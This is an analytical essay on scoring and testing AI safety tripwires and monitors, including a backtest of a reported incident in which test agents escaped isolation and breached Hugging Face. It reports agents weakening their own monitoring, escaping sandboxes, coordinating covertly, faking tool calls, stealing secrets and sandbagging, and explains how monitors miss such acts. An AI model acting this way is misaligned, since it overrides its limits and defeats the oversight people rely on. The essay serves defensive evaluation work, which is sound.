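A written policy can require an AI company's managers to respond to every alarm, whereas households can decide for themselves whether to go down to the basement. But the managers can also rewrite the policy, and a run of alarms that look false would give them an argument for doing so.

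### When a successful warning looks false

A warning that people act on may prevent the event it predicted. The record will then show an alarm with no disaster after it, just as it would for a false alarm. People often call this the prevention paradox. Alessi and Detken mention it as a reason for central bankers to hesitate. A bank that correctly raises interest rates to stop a dangerous boom may face criticism for being too strict, because nobody can see the crash it prevented.

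The distortion can be severe. Suppose 12 countries are heading for a crisis. An indicator warns 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms elsewhere. The warned governments act, and 8 of the 10 that were heading for a crisis prevent it.

| | True performance | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 83% | 50% |
| False-alarm ratio | 50% | 90% |

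The indicator looks worse on both measures because governments used it well. Someone who recalibrated it on this record might raise the cutoff or abandon it. BIS warns of a related problem with its own indicators. Stricter banking regulation may weaken the historical relationship between credit and crises.

A warning can look like a false alarm if people respond to it and prevent the harm. Tornado forecasters mostly avoid this problem because a warning can save people but can't stop a tornado, so they score the warning by whether a tornado occurred, not by the number of deaths. AI evaluators can likewise score an old alarm by retesting the model with its safeguards removed. This method doesn't work for tripwires on harm itself, such as a limit on yearly losses from cybercrime. If losses stay low after an alarm, evaluators can't tell from the losses alone whether the safeguards worked or there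 was nothing to prevent.

### Scoring forecasts of AI thresholds

Nobody can yet score AI tripwires against catastrophes, but people can score predictions of when models will cross a cutoff. Crossings are much more common than catastrophes, and many happen within months.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives event *i* a probability *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *n* events is

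Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)².

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives four models probabilities of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of crossing a cutoff by a certain date, and only the first two cross it. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is their average, 0.075.

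Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes a crossing has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so. Saying 5% to avoid causing alarm would worsen the expected score to about 0.18.

A prediction can be scored only if everyone can agree on whether it came true. "Some model will complete the 32-step simulated network attack by the end of June 2026" would have been easy to score, and it would have been correct. A prediction about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would have been harder to score, because the company changed the wording in May. A forecaster who predicted in April that a model would cross the threshold by July could be right under the old wording and wrong under the new. A prediction about a threshold should therefore quote it in full and name someone outside the company to judge the result.

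Very few forecasts about advanced AI have been resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic weakness of the field, because without resolved forecasts nobody can check calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The best-known forecasts also concern distant events. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Framing a question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

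Revisions of that size show that a developer shouldn't schedule its safeguards around a single date from either survey, although they don't show which survey was closer to the truth. The Centre for the Governance of AI has forecast how many models will pass the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Forecasts like this are more useful for testing forecasters because anyone with good compute data can check them soon.

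However, a good Brier score isn't enough for a tripwire. Suppose a certain kind of dangerous crossing has a 5% chance of happening each time. A forecaster who always says 5% will have an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 1% will average 0.0491. The difference is tiny, but a developer with an action point of 2% would respond every time on the first forecaster's advice and never on the second's. The Brier score also penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, whereas a developer usually has much more to lose from an underestimate. Evaluators should therefore also score the decisions that forecasts would have led to, using the loss function with a *θ* that reflects the harms.

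Past errors can also help set the lead time. Suppose a developer's safeguards take four months to build, and it has compared 20 earlier forecasts with the dates on which models crossed the cutoffs. In the worst case, the crossing came ten months before the forecast date. To have its safeguards ready even if that error recurs, the developer has to start work 14 months before the next forecast date instead of four.

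Twenty forecasts may contain less information than they seem to, for the same reason that 24 booms did. If AI progress speeds up one year, models will cross many cutoffs early, and every forecast from the year before will be wrong in the same direction. The developer should test its lead time on forecasts from several years. Until it has them, it should add more time than the worst error so far suggests.

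## Testing a tripwire before any disaster has happened

AI evaluators have no past catastrophes on which to test a tripwire. Engineers at chemical plants have a similar problem with emergency shutdown systems, which may go unused for decades. They test these systems by triggering a shutdown on purpose.

### Proof tests and dormant faults

A shutdown system can break without anyone noticing. If an emergency valve rusts open, the plant runs normally until the valve has to close. Engineers call these dormant faults and look for them with proof tests, in which they trigger the system on purpose. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, rates them by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system won't work when it is needed.

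That probability depends on how often engineers test. Let *λ* be the rate at which dormant faults appear and *T* the time between tests, and assume that each test finds every fault and engineers repair it at once. At time *t* after a test, the probability that a fault is present is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, which is close to *λt* when faults are rare. The average over the whole interval is

(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2.

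The formula divides by 2 because a fault that appears between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. A system that develops one hidden fault every ten years will fail on about 5% of demands if engineers test it yearly and about 0.4% if they test it monthly.

Frequent testing doesn't help with faults that the test can't find. If the test in this example finds only 80% of faults, the other 20% build up for as long as the system is in use. Over ten years, they add about ten percentage points to the probability of failure.

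AI tripwires can have dormant faults too. A software update may stop logs from reaching a monitor, or a new model may recognise a test that older models didn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Faults like these tend to appear when something changes rather than at a steady rate, so a developer should test its tripwires after every new model or major update as well as on a schedule.

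### Planted positives

To test whether a tripwire fires, evaluators need models they know are over the threshold. They can make these by training models to have a hidden ability or fault, then give them, along with ordinary models, to a second team that doesn't know which are which. The share of the altered models that the second team fails to identify is an estimate of the miss rate.

Two blind studies from 2025 had mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues gave testers five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the testers couldn't reliably tell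 which ones. Further training on the test tasks brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which could cause false alarms.

Studies this small can't establish a miss rate. If a tripwire's true miss rate is *m*, it will catch all of *n* independent planted positives with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *m* is about −*m* when *m* is small, so

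*m* ≈ 3/*n*.

The number of planted positives that a developer needs therefore depends on how low a miss rate it has to demonstrate:

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted positives needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 44% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3.2% | 93 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 44% and 3.2% rows come from the earlier invented example. If a miss costs $10 billion, a clean result can clear a model only when the test's miss rate is 44% or lower. If a miss causes harm on the scale of Covid-19, the limit is 3.2%.

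One miss raises the number of cases needed for the 5% bound from 59 to 93, and two misses raise it to 124. The developer has to choose the number of cases before testing, because adding cases after a miss until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

The cases also have to be independent. If sixty models are built from six recipes, ten from each, and results within a recipe have a correlation of 0.5, the sixty provide roughly as much evidence as 11 independent cases. A perfect record would then still be compatible with a miss rate of about 24%.

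### Why planted cases may be too easy

The bound applies only to the kind of case that the builders planted, and real dangerous models may be harder to catch. Builders can plant only faults they have thought of, and the testers have probably thought of the same ones. Huang and colleagues' simulated failures had the same problem. Deliberately training an ability into a model may leave traces that ordinary training would not. Testers who know they are in a trial may also search harder than they would in a routine evaluation, and the model it is most important to catch may be better at recognising a test than any the builders can make today.

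Suppose 70% of real dangerous models resemble the planted ones. If the tripwire misses 5% of the models that resemble them and half of the rest, its overall miss rate is 18.5%, although the trial measured 5%. Planted cases can also be too hard to detect, if their builders put more effort into fooling the testers than a real model would. Evaluators can partly address these problems by adding planted positives to routine evaluations without notice and by having several independent teams build them.

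### Known negatives

Evaluators also need models they know are below the threshold, because a tripwire that always fired would catch every planted positive. Older and weaker models are the easiest to find, but they can make a tripwire look better than it is, because even one based on a saturated question set wouldn't fire on a model from 2020. The most informative negatives are recent models just below the threshold, but they are also the hardest to be sure about. A developer could make one by training a capable model without the relevant dangerous material.

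For a monitor that watches AI agents at work, the negatives are the many ordinary sessions. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand of them, it will produce 1,000 false alarms per million. According to the website LLMBase, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts that needed human review. To calculate a false-alarm rate from that count, OpenAI would have to subtract the correct alerts and divide the rest by the number of harmless sessions.

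LLMBase also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that staff had independently reported. This is reassuring only about misbehaviour obvious enough for a person to notice. Finding subtler misbehaviour that the monitor missed requires searching the sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods, alongside red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

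### What happened before the Hugging Face breach

Evaluators can also backtest a tripwire on a single real incident by running it on the incident's records to see when it would have fired.

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, highly persistent research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got around these restrictions through Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been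 looking for clues about how the test was scored.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the signals that came before the breach and the company's response to each:

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access around this time |
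| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Responders found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
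| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, nine days after the breach began and 23 days after the June 27 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

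The alarm sounded on June 27 and responders found the cause, but the run continued, possibly because network scanning looks normal during a hacking test. A week later, responders treated the administrator access as a serious compromise, but the incident response leaders still didn't see the significance of the message board.

This account of what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, but the agreed scope of their investigation did not include the safeguards or the company's response.

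### Which cutoff would have fired earlier

Simple rules can be tested against OpenAI's timeline of the incident. The table counts back from 04:38 UTC on July 11, when the agents first got internal data from a Hugging Face production server. Each rule has two results because OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6.

| Rule | First firing | First firing after the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| A message passes between agents that should be isolated | May 12, 59 days before | July 8, 2.5 days before |
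| An agent makes disallowed contact with the internet | May 26, 45 days before | July 8, 3 days before |
| An agent gains administrator access to Artifactory | June 26, 14 days before | July 13, 2 days after |
| The security tool raises an alert about agents | June 27, about 2 weeks before | July 19, 8 days after |

The first two rules would have given warning both times. The rule on administrator access would have worked in June but not in July, because the agents breached Hugging Face before they regained that access. A tripwire on one step of an attack can fail when attackers take the steps in a different order.

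Acting on the May signals might have done more than stop a single run. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11 and that the model had access to messages left by earlier models. OpenAI found that data sharing between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model.

We know much less about how often each rule would have raised a false alarm, because nobody has published results for ordinary weeks. METR estimates that in the part of Artifactory that held the main message board, fewer than 5% of the entries that weren't messages looked like legitimate use. This suggests that an alarm on unusual entries there would nearly always have been right, but the estimate comes from an initial look at data collected around the time of an attack. In a quiet week, most entries would presumably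 be legitimate, and a much larger share of the alarms could be false.

The exact rule also matters. Some of OpenAI's research workloads were allowed to browse the web, so an alarm on *any* outside contact would have gone off constantly. An alarm on *disallowed* contact avoids this, but the monitor needs data on what each workload is allowed to do. A rule on messages between agents has to make the same distinction, because OpenAI lets some agents work together through an official tool.

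An alarm on May 26 would have been correct if the threshold was an agent escaping its test environment, but false if the threshold was a break-in at another company within 30 days. Escape is the better threshold because investigators can confirm it within hours, without waiting for harm.

An alarm on escapes would probably have fired many times in 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and that its monitor had not rated all of them as severe as expected. The company also notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. These alarms would have been correct, so a developer that wanted fewer of them would have had to fix the escapes rather than raise the cutoff.

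Of the rules in the table, disallowed internet contact is the best candidate. It gave the longest warning in July, and it has few harmless explanations if the permissions are accurate. OpenAI would need to test it on ordinary evaluations before relying on it. By the same arithmetic as for misses, 299 independent runs without a false alarm would show that the rule fires wrongly on fewer than 1% of ordinary evaluations.

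### OpenAI's own replay

OpenAI replayed the incident with the monitoring system it expanded afterwards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That timing fits an escape on the night of July 9. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching the internet nearly two days before that, so an alarm on the first disallowed contact could have come even earlier.

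The result shows that the new monitor can catch this attack, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying the attack. Catching one attack out of one is also compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a monitor were tested on these incidents and caught all 44, its miss rate would be below about 7%, assuming the incidents are independent. But the list contains only incidents that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to catch.

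The records can be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The ones METR found were small experiments, and the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. A monitor that does well on these agents might do much worse on agents that reveal less.

A recording also can't show how agents would react to being interrupted, so a developer has to test that by putting the model back into the situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The reruns weren't exact because the model didn't always try the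 same thing again.

One of the misses deserved a higher rating. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout prevented the damage. Evaluators should rate a miss by what the attempted action would have done, because the next attempt may not time out.

### Drills from alarm to completed response

A replay usually ends when the alarm sounds, but the June 27 alert shows that an alarm can work without changing what happens next. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, a severe alert on June 27 should have stopped the run, because responders had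 already confirmed that the agents were misusing Artifactory.

A written rule doesn't guarantee a fast response. On September 20, an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor caught this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but Mediafax reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) also reports in its headline that the "kill switch failed".

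The July 19 response had been slower. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems and took full control of a host machine.

Drills can expose such delays before a real emergency. The developer triggers an alarm on a harmless run, at a time the responders don't expect, and measures how long it takes until the run has ended and its credentials no longer work. Timing how long people take to notice, decide and act shows which steps are slow. Some drills should take place at night, and they should include whoever has the authority to stop an expensive training run.

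The 3/*n* bound also applies to drills. If 20 drills all finish on time, the true share of late responses could still be as high as 14%.

Whether a response comes in time depends on how fast the danger develops. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A response that takes two and a half hours would finish well within the 30 hours of warning in OpenAI's replay. If future agents moved 15 times as fast, the warning would shrink to two hours and the same response would come too late.

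Automatic shutdown removes the time people spend deciding. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control, modelled on emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors and trading halts in stock markets. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise step by step. A drill for those measures has to test people's judgement as well as the technical systems.

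OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if staff don't answer an alert within a short time. This would make false alarms more disruptive, because any that staff didn't dismiss in time would stop the run. The shutdown mechanism would also need proof tests. If it developed a dormant fault once a year on average, it would fail about 12% of the times it was needed with quarterly tests, and about 1% with weekly ones.
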